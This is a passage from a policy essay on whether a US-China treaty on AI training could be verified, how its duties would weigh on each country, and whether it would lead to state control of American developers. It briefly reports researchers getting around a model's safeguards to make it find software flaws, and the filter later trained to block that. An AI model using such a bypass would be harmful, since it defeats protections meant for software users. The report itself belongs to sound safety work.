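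There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered or approved this production. The violations lasted for about five years and mostly stopped within a year or so of their exposure, which is good evidence that the central government can make scattered private firms obey a treaty. But it either did not know about the violations or did not act on them until foreign scientists published their measurements. Those measurements came from monitors in South Korea and Japan, which Chinese officials could not tamper with. A training run emits no gas that foreign monitors could detect, so an outside government would have to rely on less certain evidence, such as electricity use and chip purchases.

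### Civil nuclear power

China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging example, although its regulator is not independent either. The National Nuclear Safety Administration belongs to the environment ministry and supervises powerful state companies, but it has technical experts and has invited foreign specialists to review its work. Five days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks. Inspectors spent about nine months examining 41 reactors that were operating or under construction, and the suspension lasted until October 2012.

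The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects some Chinese nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons. China, like the United States, is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so it decides which facilities to offer, and the agency selects a few from that list. These inspections show that Chinese state companies can work with foreign inspectors, but they don't show how Beijing would respond if inspectors asked to see something it preferred to hide.

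AI would also be harder to supervise than nuclear power. A few state groups run China's reactors, which take years to build and are hard to hide. An AI regulator would have to track private developers that can rent computing power from many suppliers. The nuclear example supports only the conclusion that a regulator without political independence can do competent technical work if the leadership wants the rules to succeed.

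### Firm-level and state-level cheating

The smog and CFC-11 cases were mainly firm-level cheating, in which companies hid violations from the central government, sometimes with local help. In state-level cheating, the national government knows of the violation or orders it. Local officials complicate this distinction because international law counts their acts as China's even when they are deceiving Beijing. But if a city hid a training run, a central government that wanted to keep the treaty would share Washington's aim of finding and stopping it.

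China's ties to its developers should make cheating by firms less common, because Beijing can learn about a hidden training run from the records of state-run data centres and can punish the firm's founder severely. But this works only if officials check those records and report what they find.

The Chinese state's ties to its developers would not stop the state itself from cheating on a treaty. Beijing may not want to cheat, but if it did cheat, those ties would make it easier to hide, because the leadership could use them to keep a developer quiet. The American government has run secret programmes too, but it would have more trouble keeping an unwilling private company silent.

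Foreign observers might not be able to tell at first whether a developer was deceiving Beijing or Beijing was hiding the run itself, because in both cases a data centre would be using more power than its declared work could explain. Beijing's response would offer a clue. If officials stopped the run within days and shared the data centre's records, the developer had probably acted alone. If they cited national security and delayed, Beijing's involvement would seem more likely, although a government embarrassed by a disobedient company might also stall. Reports from Chinese agencies could help expose a company that was deceiving Beijing, but the United States could not rely on them if Beijing was hiding the run.

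## Do equal duties weigh more heavily on the American side?

Some American critics of AI arms control argue that a treaty with the same wording for the United States and China would restrain only the United States. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this argument most directly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur. They expect American companies to more or less obey a treaty because the United States has the rule of law, but they expect Communist Party members to make sure that nobody in China obeys it. They recommend strict export controls and faster American development instead.

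Their argument has three premises:

1. American law makes treaties bind companies at home.
2. Chinese authorities can decide that a treaty will not bind theirs.
3. Outsiders cannot tell when the Chinese authorities have done so.

Dodge and Hochberg also claim that Beijing intends to cheat, but the argument is stronger without that claim. If China could cheat unnoticed, an American president would have a reason to refuse the treaty, whatever Beijing intended. In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) similarly expects compliance to be "genuine and observable" in democracies and optional in authoritarian states.

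### Would American law hold American companies to a treaty?

American companies would have few obligations under the treaty until Congress passed a law to carry it out, but most would probably comply with that law. A large developer has too many employees, lawyers and investors to hide a big training run easily, and American companies have obeyed instructions weaker than a statute. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a vague letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. The company withdrew them from public release, as Dodge and Hochberg note in the journal version of their article.

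Research on human rights treaties gives the premise some support. Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, studied more than 160 countries and argued that such treaties work largely through domestic enforcement. She cites evidence that full democracies torture less after ratifying the Convention Against Torture than they otherwise would, while non-democracies torture more. A treaty that courts and legislatures can enforce burdens a government more because it takes decisions away from that government. Hathaway therefore expected democracies with poor human rights records to hesitate before joining, while dictatorships with equally poor records could sign freely.

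Her evidence applies only partly to AI treaties. No government would torture its own citizens to punish another government for torture, so countries have no direct way to retaliate when another breaks a human rights treaty. But if China broke an AI treaty, the United States could respond by resuming its own training. That prospect would give China a reason to comply that does not depend on Chinese courts.

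The rule of law may matter more than democracy for whether countries keep their treaty commitments. Among countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments, those with a strong rule of law broke it much less often, while democracy alone made little difference. But countries choose which commitments to accept. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined whether countries comply with the same rule because the commitment compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. If Washington signed only an AI treaty that it could easily comply with, its compliance would not show that the treaty was a heavy burden.

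### Secret programmes and open exits

Dodge and Hochberg write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" while Cold War agreements were in force. This is too strong as a general rule about the United States. The country ratified the Convention Against Torture in 1994, but from 2002 the CIA waterboarded prisoners at secret sites abroad, relying on Justice Department opinions that defined torture very narrowly. Journalists exposed the opinions in 2004 and the secret prisons in 2005, but no American court stopped the programme, which President Obama formally ended in 2009.

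Private companies can keep a government's secrets too. After the attacks of September 2001, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without court warrants. That programme did not concern a treaty, but it stayed secret for about four years, until the press revealed it in December 2005. A developer can train a frontier model in months, so if Washington ordered a secret training run and the developer was willing, an American newspaper might reveal it far too late to help China.

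The United States can also openly stop complying with a treaty by leaving it. Chatham House, a British think tank, points to recent American withdrawals from climate accords and the World Health Organization. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Courts have not prevented such exits. When members of Congress sued over President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979.

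American law is therefore better at making companies comply with a treaty than at stopping a president from withdrawing from it. Open withdrawal is less dangerous to the other side than secret cheating because it comes with a warning. But Chinese leaders could worry that the United States would learn a great deal about Chinese data centres and then withdraw.

### Could Beijing ignore its promise?

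The Chinese leadership could probably order a developer to disregard a treaty, and no Chinese court would stop it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing would want to, citing trade agreements where they say China has taken the benefits and used state power to avoid the obligations. This is relevant evidence of how Beijing treats inconvenient rules, but it is weaker evidence about a security agreement that the United States could abandon as soon as it discovered a serious violation.

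Their other explanation for China's interest in arms control partly weakens the first. They say China is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing the United States while speeding up its own development. If that is right, Beijing would have some reason to preserve the treaty, because it would lose American restraint if Washington caught it cheating. It might still take the risk, especially if a hidden training run could close the gap.

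The claim that Party members would ensure disobedience also assumes that Chinese officials all want the same thing. The CFC-11 case suggests they don't, since Beijing suppressed illegal production that some local officers had protected. The assumption is sound when the state itself cheats, but not when firms hide their cheating from Beijing.

### What the Allies knew about German rearmament

Dodge and Hochberg compare China with Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (2023), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how the Allies checked compliance. About 400 officers could go anywhere in Germany at any time, and they carried out 33,381 inspections. They also paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of hidden weapons they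 helped to find.

These inspections found a lot. In 1921 Germany sped up its disarmament after the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region. A later general inspection, with more than 2,000 visits in five months, found that Germany had complied in 95% of cases. The Allies thought the other 5% serious enough to delay withdrawing troops from the Rhineland.

The German army hid some of its most important work in the Soviet Union, where it tested poison gas and trained pilots. The inspectors could not find hard evidence of this, partly because the army did not tell its own government how far the cooperation went. In late 1926 German Social Democrats leaked the story to the *Manchester Guardian*. Days later, the Allies still agreed to withdraw the inspectors. They wanted better relations with Germany, and the British member of the inspection commission believed they had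 agreed to the withdrawal in return for a recent security pact.

Dodge and Hochberg accept that the Allies knew of German violations and lacked the will to punish them. Versailles is therefore poor support for the premise that outsiders cannot detect violations, although it is a good warning that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. The treaty was also unequal, since the victors imposed it on one country.

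Weimar Germany also doesn't fit the contrast between law-abiding democracies and authoritarian cheats. It had elections, opposition newspapers and courts, but its judges sometimes protected violations of the Treaty of Versailles. In November 1931 Germany's highest court sentenced the journalists Carl von Ossietzky and Walter Kreiser to 18 months in prison for revealing that the army was secretly building an air force. A strong legal system helps a treaty only if the law favours people who expose violations.

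### What satellites saw in the Soviet Union

The evidence from Soviet arms control, Dodge and Hochberg's other comparison, is mixed. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union took complaints about each other's conduct to a private commission in Geneva. Before Ronald Reagan became president, the Soviets either explained or stopped the practices that Washington challenged, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*.

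A more serious case began in the summer of 1983, when an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction deep inside Siberia. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) reported the discovery within weeks. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders. The Soviet representative in Geneva called the American complaint groundless, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation only in 1989.

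The United States did not have to keep complying while it waited. In June 1985 Reagan said he would reconsider whether to keep observing SALT II, an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, unless the Soviets corrected their alleged violations (*SALT Shakers* (1985)). The next year the United States exceeded one of the agreement's limits.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument better. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. The treaty had no inspections, and when an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in 1979, Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, after the state had used a nominally civilian body to cheat for more than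 fifteen years.

### Could outsiders see a training run?

Whether AI is as easy to detect as a radar or as hard to detect as a germ laboratory is central to the argument. Koonin thinks it is even harder to detect than biological weapons. He argues that training a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. He adds that a bedroom or a bunker can now serve as a laboratory.

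A rough calculation supports the comparison with a weather forecast better than the one with a bedroom. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a 70-billion-parameter model that learns from 15 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. At the efficiency developers commonly reach, 2,000 H100 chips would finish in about three months. Those chips would have cost roughly $60 million in 2025 and would need a few megawatts of power, so they could easily sit unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre.

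The premise is therefore strong for the MIRI draft, which would ban such a run. It is weaker for the sample duty if negotiators set the threshold near the frontier, where a developer may need many tens of thousands of chips. Analysts can spot a site of that size in satellite images and estimate its power use, but they cannot tell from the images what its chips are doing.

Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time and model weights cannot be inspected or capped. Yet they also want the United States to control chips, including those already in circulation, and cloud access. They acknowledge that enforcement is poor today. For example, Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. To enforce the controls much better, Washington would have to know where the chips were, which would also help it check compliance with a treaty. It would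 learn less about chips that China makes itself.

Uncertainty about China affects even American politicians who worry about AI. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) note that Vice President JD Vance did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not. They propose checks built into the chips.

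The claim that equal duties restrain only one side is therefore too broad, but if foreign monitoring is weak, it would probably be easier for Beijing than for Washington to hide a training run it had ordered.

### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how much this difference might matter. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses L if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is p, the government's expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G/(G + L).

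The numbers here are invented. Let G be 1 and L be 3, so cheating is worthwhile when the chance of detection is below 0.25. Each country faces foreign detection by the rival's satellites, spies and inspectors, and domestic detection by employees, journalists and courts at home. If the two are independent, the combined chance of detection is 1 − (1 − foreign) × (1 − domestic).

| Country | Foreign detection | Domestic detection | Combined chance | Expected result of cheating |
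|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −1.40 |
| China | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | −1.60 |
| China | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.335 | −0.34 |

With foreign detection at 0.2, the same treaty deters the United States and just fails to deter China, as Dodge and Hochberg would predict. Raising foreign detection to 0.3 deters both. China's domestic detection is still a tenth of America's, but this no longer affects the decision because foreign detection alone exceeds the 0.25 needed for deterrence. The United States would not need to make China more open if its own monitoring were good enough.

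The result is equally sensitive to the gain from successful cheating and the loss from being caught. If success were worth twice as much, the threshold would rise to 0.4 and China would cheat even with the better monitoring. One reason the gain might be large, according to Dodge and Hochberg, is that a government that breaks an arms agreement learns about the restricted technology while the compliant side does not. If the other side's response were so weak that L fell to 0.5, which is close to what happened under Versailles, cheating would be worthwhile whenever the chance of detection was below about 0.67, and both countries would cheat in every row of the table.

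The model also leaves out several things:

- Foreign and domestic detection are not really independent. Spies often depend on insiders, so a country that silences its employees lowers both.
- Detection may come too late to matter.
- Monitors raise false alarms, which could wreck a treaty that both sides were keeping.
- A government can leave the treaty instead of cheating.
- The figures cover only state-level cheating. If a Chinese company were deceiving Beijing, the government's access to state-run data centres might make domestic detection much higher than 0.05.

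The example shows why a small improvement in monitoring could matter more than a large difference between the two political systems. Nobody knows the real values, so it cannot establish whether China would cheat.

### What a cap would cost the leader

Even if both countries complied fully, a cap on training could restrict one more than the other. Dodge and Hochberg argue that a slowdown would favour China because it is behind. Whether they are right depends on how high the cap is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the largest American training run uses 100 units of computation and the largest Chinese run uses 30. A cap at 100 would stop American developers from going further, while Chinese developers could more than triple their runs and catch up.

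Under a cap of 30 units, neither country could train anything larger, but Americans could keep using the models they had already trained with 100 units if the treaty allowed it, as the MIRI draft does. China could not train an equivalent in the usual way. The American lead would last until researchers learned to get as much from 30 units as they once got from 100. This would take about a year at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, unless the treaty restricted that research too.

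The leader's loss also depends on how far ahead it is. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a popular ranking based on users' votes placed the best models from several Chinese and American companies in a tie for first, but it warns that developers can game such rankings. American companies probably have a larger advantage in computing power than in model quality. A cap on training would waste only some of that advantage, because they could still use the chips to run existing models for customers.

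The sample duty contains no cap, so it would burden the leader much less than a cap would. But China would learn from the declarations when American developers were about to attempt a larger training run than anyone had done before. The United States would learn less from China's declarations while China was catching up.

### Open-weight models under a treaty

A duty to keep the weights of powerful models secure would fall more heavily on China because many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models this way. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the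 site were based on Chinese ones.

Publishing helps these companies make money indirectly. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and hopes users will pay for its cloud services. Smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai have had less computing infrastructure of their own, so they have relied more on customers who run the models elsewhere. By March 2025 at least 72 local governments in China had adopted versions of DeepSeek's models. Researchers also like open releases for the recognition these bring abroad. The best-known American companies, by contrast, mostly sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights private, so for them the duty would mainly mean spending more on security against theft.

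Beijing would also lose some influence under the duty. Chinese diplomats present open models as a fairer alternative to American export controls, especially in poorer countries. A treaty that stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models would weaken that message and might push foreign users back towards American services.

But this burden could shrink. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that Beijing's support for open models might not last, particularly after a serious accident or a threat to national security. In 2026 Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. If Beijing restricted publication for its own reasons, a treaty would add little to the burden. The duty would also apply to American companies that publish weights, including OpenAI, which has released gpt-oss-120b.

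A ban on publishing model weights would be unusually easy to check, because anyone can see that a company has posted them online and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Theft is much harder to notice, so a duty to protect weights from spies would be harder to check.

### Legal exposure and secrets

China would face more risk than the United States under the law of attribution, because it has many more officials, funds and public institutes close to its developers. Its informal power over those developers would also mean it had to do more to meet a duty to take reasonable steps. But a breach by China would be harder to prove.

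Inspections would threaten commercial secrets mainly in the United States. American developers keep their best models and methods private, and the inspectors would come from China, whose companies would benefit most from stealing them. A Chinese company that publishes its weights has less to lose, although it may still want to protect its training data and code. Chatham House notes that companies everywhere have commercial reasons to resist disclosing such information.

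State secrets would be at risk in both countries. Chatham House says China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, which makes a binding agreement politically untenable for now. Chinese data centres may also hold chips that American export controls should have kept out, so an honest inventory could expose smugglers and lead to tighter controls. The United States has military and intelligence customers to protect, and some of them rely on the same companies as civilian customers.

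### Which side would bear more of each duty

The table covers the case where both governments try to comply, and its judgments are inferences from conditions in late 2026. If China could cheat more safely, that would be a separate disadvantage for the United States. It would matter most for declarations and caps, which depend heavily on each side finding hidden runs.

| Duty | Heavier burden | Main reason |
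|---|---|---|
| Declare large runs | United States, moderately | Congress would have to pass a law, and the leader's plans are more valuable to a rival |
| Admit inspectors | Unclear | The United States has warrant rules and more trade secrets to protect; China risks exposing state secrets and restricted chips |
| Cap training | United States, if the cap is above China's current level | The leader must stop while the follower catches up; a lower cap could preserve the lead for a time |
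| Secure weights | China | More of its leading developers depend on publishing them |
| Report incidents | United States, slightly | Its companies' reports could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, though some states already require them |

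## Would a treaty push American AI governance toward state control?

The obvious remedy for the heavier burden a treaty would place on the United States is to give the federal government more power over American developers. Critics fear that a treaty meant to restrain companies would lead to the government running them.

### Four degrees of control

A government's control over a developer can take four forms, from the mildest to the strongest:

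- It can see. The developer must tell officials what it is doing or let them look.
- It can forbid. Officials can block a training run, a release or a customer.
- It can direct. Officials can make the developer do something it would not have chosen, such as building a model for the army.
- It can own. The state holds enough of the votes or assets to run the developer itself.

A government can own part of a developer without having the milder forms of control over it, as the city of Yangzhou does with its small stake in Moonshot.

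Soft nationalization is a gradual rise in government control over developers that remain privately owned, so it covers the first three forms. The term is easy to stretch too far. American banks and drug companies report to regulators constantly and need permission for much of what they do, yet nobody calls them nationalized. If officials gain only the ability to see what a developer is doing, the change is hard to tell apart from ordinary regulation. The term fits much better once they can direct the developer.

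| Treaty duty | What officials must see | What they must forbid | What they must direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large training runs (the sample duty) | Size, timing and place of each run | Only undeclared or unmonitored runs | Nothing |
| Cap on training | The same, plus checks against splitting a run into parts | Every run above the cap | Little |
| Ban on some research | The work of individual scientists | Whole lines of research | Possibly how laboratories assign staff and chips |

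None of these duties requires state ownership. The MIRI draft, which combines a cap with research bans, does involve some state direction, because owners of large chip clusters would have to move them into declared facilities.

### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting a treaty to bring state control runs as follows:

1. A government must control whatever it promises on its companies' behalf.
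2. The United States controls its developers less than China does.
3. The same treaty would therefore require the United States to gain more control.
4. Such control lasts, and officials extend it to other purposes.

If all four steps hold, a treaty would gradually make the American system more like the Chinese one.

### How much control a promise requires

Governments often make promises about private conduct without running the businesses involved, and how much control they need depends on what they have promised. For example, the chemical weapons law lets American officials collect declarations and arrange inspections, but it does not let them tell a factory which lawful products to make.

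To meet the sample duty, Washington would need to compel reports, check them against data-centre records, punish false ones and stop undeclared training runs. It would not need a say in what a model was for or who could buy it. The office doing this work could be fairly small. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and expects them to do so just once or twice a year.

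But Belfield also describes how a duty to declare could grow. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. As models became more dangerous, regulators might ask for a risk assessment and eventually require approval for each run, as they already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Belfield expects institutions, once in place, to create pressure to close loopholes. Because he favours this path, his account is useful evidence for the critics. However, the growth he describes depends on rising risk, which could lead to approval rules even without a treaty.

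The need to protect secrets could lead the US government to start directing developers sooner. If Chinese inspectors were going to enter an American data centre, security officials would want to decide which rooms the inspectors saw, which employees met them and where the developer kept its defence work. The government might also move military computing into its own buildings. The sample duty includes none of these measures, but they would be a natural response to foreign inspection.

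The first step of the argument is therefore true only in a weak form. A government that promises to make declarations under a treaty needs the power to collect the information and a narrow power to prohibit some activities. The United States would have to create both powers by law if it wanted them to last.

### What Washington did from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government, among other things. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, which the law firm Linklaters read as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation.

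The next dispute was over who decides what a model may do. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified government work but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No American company had received that designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March.

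Hegseth had relied on two laws for the designation. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform military work.

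In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it will probably rehear this one. The Pentagon never ordered Anthropic to build anything, but the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. If the government can make refusal that expensive, it comes close to directing what companies do.

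On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also directs them to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The section containing these instructions cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reads this limit as confirming the administration's voluntary approach.

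Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power, sending Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

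The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

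Anthropic also promised to give designated officials expanded early access to its most capable models, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide significant computing power for their research. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, but the government's power to forbid had helped produce commitments that it had not formally ordered.

Politicians also raised the idea of public ownership in the same weeks. In early June, Trump showed interest in government stakes in leading developers; his administration had already taken one in the chip maker Intel. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Neither had led to a known federal stake in a frontier developer by December 2026.

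The latest step, a one-page pact signed at the White House on 29 September, was again voluntary. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it contains no penalties, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

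### How much of the gap with China is left?

These events make the second step of the argument weaker than it was in 2023. Washington took a commercial product away from its users in one evening, without a new law or a court hearing, probably about as fast as China's regulators could have done it. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that export controls now act as a de facto licensing system for American models, and that China is moving toward similar restrictions on its own.

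The answer depends on the kind of control:

- On seeing, China learns about services when companies register them, while American officials see some models earlier through voluntary testing. Neither is known to have a regular system for learning about training runs before they start.
- On forbidding, both governments can block a release. The American power depends on export and security laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and nobody has shown that it covers training inside the United States.
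- On directing, China is well ahead, because a founder cannot safely refuse the leadership. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, sued it and won one of its two cases.
- On owning, China has many small stakes and the United States has no known ones.

Military work complicates the comparison. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, claims there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry. It also describes Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency on cyber operations against China. The claim about Chinese laboratories is hard to check from outside because China's intelligence law imposes secrecy. Still, a private American company can be closer to its country's armed forces than a Chinese company with state shareholders.

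The two systems therefore differ less on what the sample duty requires than they do in general. The American government would need information about training runs that China also seems to lack. In one respect the June order already goes further than the sample duty, because testers who use an unreleased model learn more about it than an official who reads a declaration. But developers can decline the testing, while the duty would legally require them to declare their runs.

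### Would rivalry bring more control than a treaty?

By contrast, the Cairo Review essay holds that soft nationalization is already under way in the United States and that the risk of nationalization will rise in both countries without an agreement with China on guardrails. State control in the United States is certainly growing without a treaty, but it is harder to show that rivalry without an agreement would produce more state control than an agreement would.

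Mutual suspicion leads both governments to tighten their control of AI laboratories. When Washington tightens its hold on a laboratory, Beijing sees it as a weapons project and does the same with its own, which then alarms Washington. According to The Cairo Review, American developers make this worse when they compare AI to a nuclear weapon in their warnings, because the comparison gives both governments a reason to treat it as one.

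The essay expects American control to rise in stages. Officials would first gain visibility, then a say over access and release, and then classified projects and priority use of chips and power. Outright nationalization would be a last resort. It identifies four events that could speed this up, and a treaty would affect them differently:

| Possible trigger | Likely effect of the sample duty |
|---|---|
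| A model crosses a dangerous threshold, for example in hacking or biology | None, since developers could still train it |
| Officials learn of a major training run too late | Much less likely, if developers comply |
| The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | Little |
| A Chinese breakthrough or other foreign shock | Less surprise from declared runs, but a new kind of shock if China cheats |

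By this reasoning, the sample duty would relieve some of the pressure but leave much of it. A cap would do more to address dangerous thresholds, but it would require more power to forbid.

The events of 2026 cannot show whether a treaty would push American AI governance toward state control. They happened without a treaty, and we cannot observe what the United States would have done under one. It is also unclear how far rivalry with China caused them. MacCarthy believes officials restricted American models partly because they suspected that entities in China could use them for attacks. The Cairo Review essay also considers possible Chinese access to Mythos but doubts that it was a main reason for the Fable restriction. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about what American forces could do with a model.

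Rivalry can also keep the government out of AI. On the day of the September pact, Trump said he would never stifle the technology and cited the American lead as a reason. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked about cooperating with China. Companies can use the same argument against domestic rules, because a country in a race has a reason not to slow its own developers. A treaty that also bound China would weaken this objection, and Congress might then accept regulation it would otherwise have rejected. So an agreement could reduce the pressure for one kind of state control, military direction, while making another kind, bans on dangerous training, easier to adopt.

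### Do such powers last and spread?

The best evidence for the fourth step comes from the laws behind the recent American actions, because in each case officials found a new use for a power they already had. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War, and Biden used it in 2023 to collect reports about AI models. In March the Pentagon applied its supply-chain designation to an American company for the first time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the June directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

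The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government expands in wars and depressions and afterwards gives up only part of what it gained. After the First World War, for example, it dismantled most of its wartime controls over industry, but it revived some of the same methods during the Depression.

Treaties and reporting rules do not always lead to state control. The 2023 reporting rule ended with a change of president. The chemical weapons law has been in force since 1998 without leading to state direction of the chemical industry. The duty to supervise private space companies dates from 1967, and Congress still has not passed a general law to carry it out. Officials may want more power in such cases but lack the votes, money or interest to get it.

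The government's power to see what AI developers are doing would probably last longer under a treaty than under an executive order. A president who scrapped the declaration office would put the United States in breach and give China a reason to stop declaring too. That durability is the purpose of a treaty, but it would also make the office harder to close if Americans came to regret it.

How far a treaty would increase state control depends partly on how officials may use developers' declarations. If the Pentagon could use them to choose which developer's chips to claim in an emergency, a record created for China's benefit would help the government direct American companies. Congress could ban such uses, but it would be harder to stop officials from drawing on what they remembered.

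### How nuclear power moved into private hands

The history of American nuclear power shows that private ownership can grow alongside international checks. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian federal commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the facilities that produced it, and private companies could work only as the commission's contractors. Two months before President Harry Truman signed the act, the United States had proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it was never adopted.

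Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954, a year after the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear device. Companies could build and own reactors with a licence, but the government still owned the fuel. In 1964 Congress let companies own the fuel too.

Foreign inspection grew during the same period. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The United States opened four small reactors to the agency's inspectors in 1962 and added the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, which belonged to private utilities, in 1964. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all American nuclear facilities except those directly important to national security. The agreement implementing his offer took effect in 1980.

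This is good evidence that foreigners can inspect an industry the state does not own, but weak evidence that international agreements cause governments to give up control. Congress opened the industry to private companies mainly because it wanted commercial nuclear power and feared falling behind other countries, and it did so before the agency existed.

The government also kept a great deal of control. Nobody may run a power reactor without a federal licence, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have permanent offices at the plants. In terms of the four degrees, Washington gave up most of its ownership of the civilian industry but kept its power to see and forbid. AI, by contrast, is starting with private companies owning the laboratories. The nuclear case can therefore show that a treaty need not lead to state ownership, but it cannot show that a lightly regulated industry would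 stay lightly regulated.

Of the government's controls over nuclear technology, control over knowledge has lasted longest. The 1946 act automatically made information about nuclear weapons design secret, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Congress kept that rule when it opened the nuclear industry to private companies, and it still applies. In March 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after another publication had printed similar information. A ban on AI research would be closer to this secrecy rule than to a reactor licence.

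### Why the Cold War produced no garrison state

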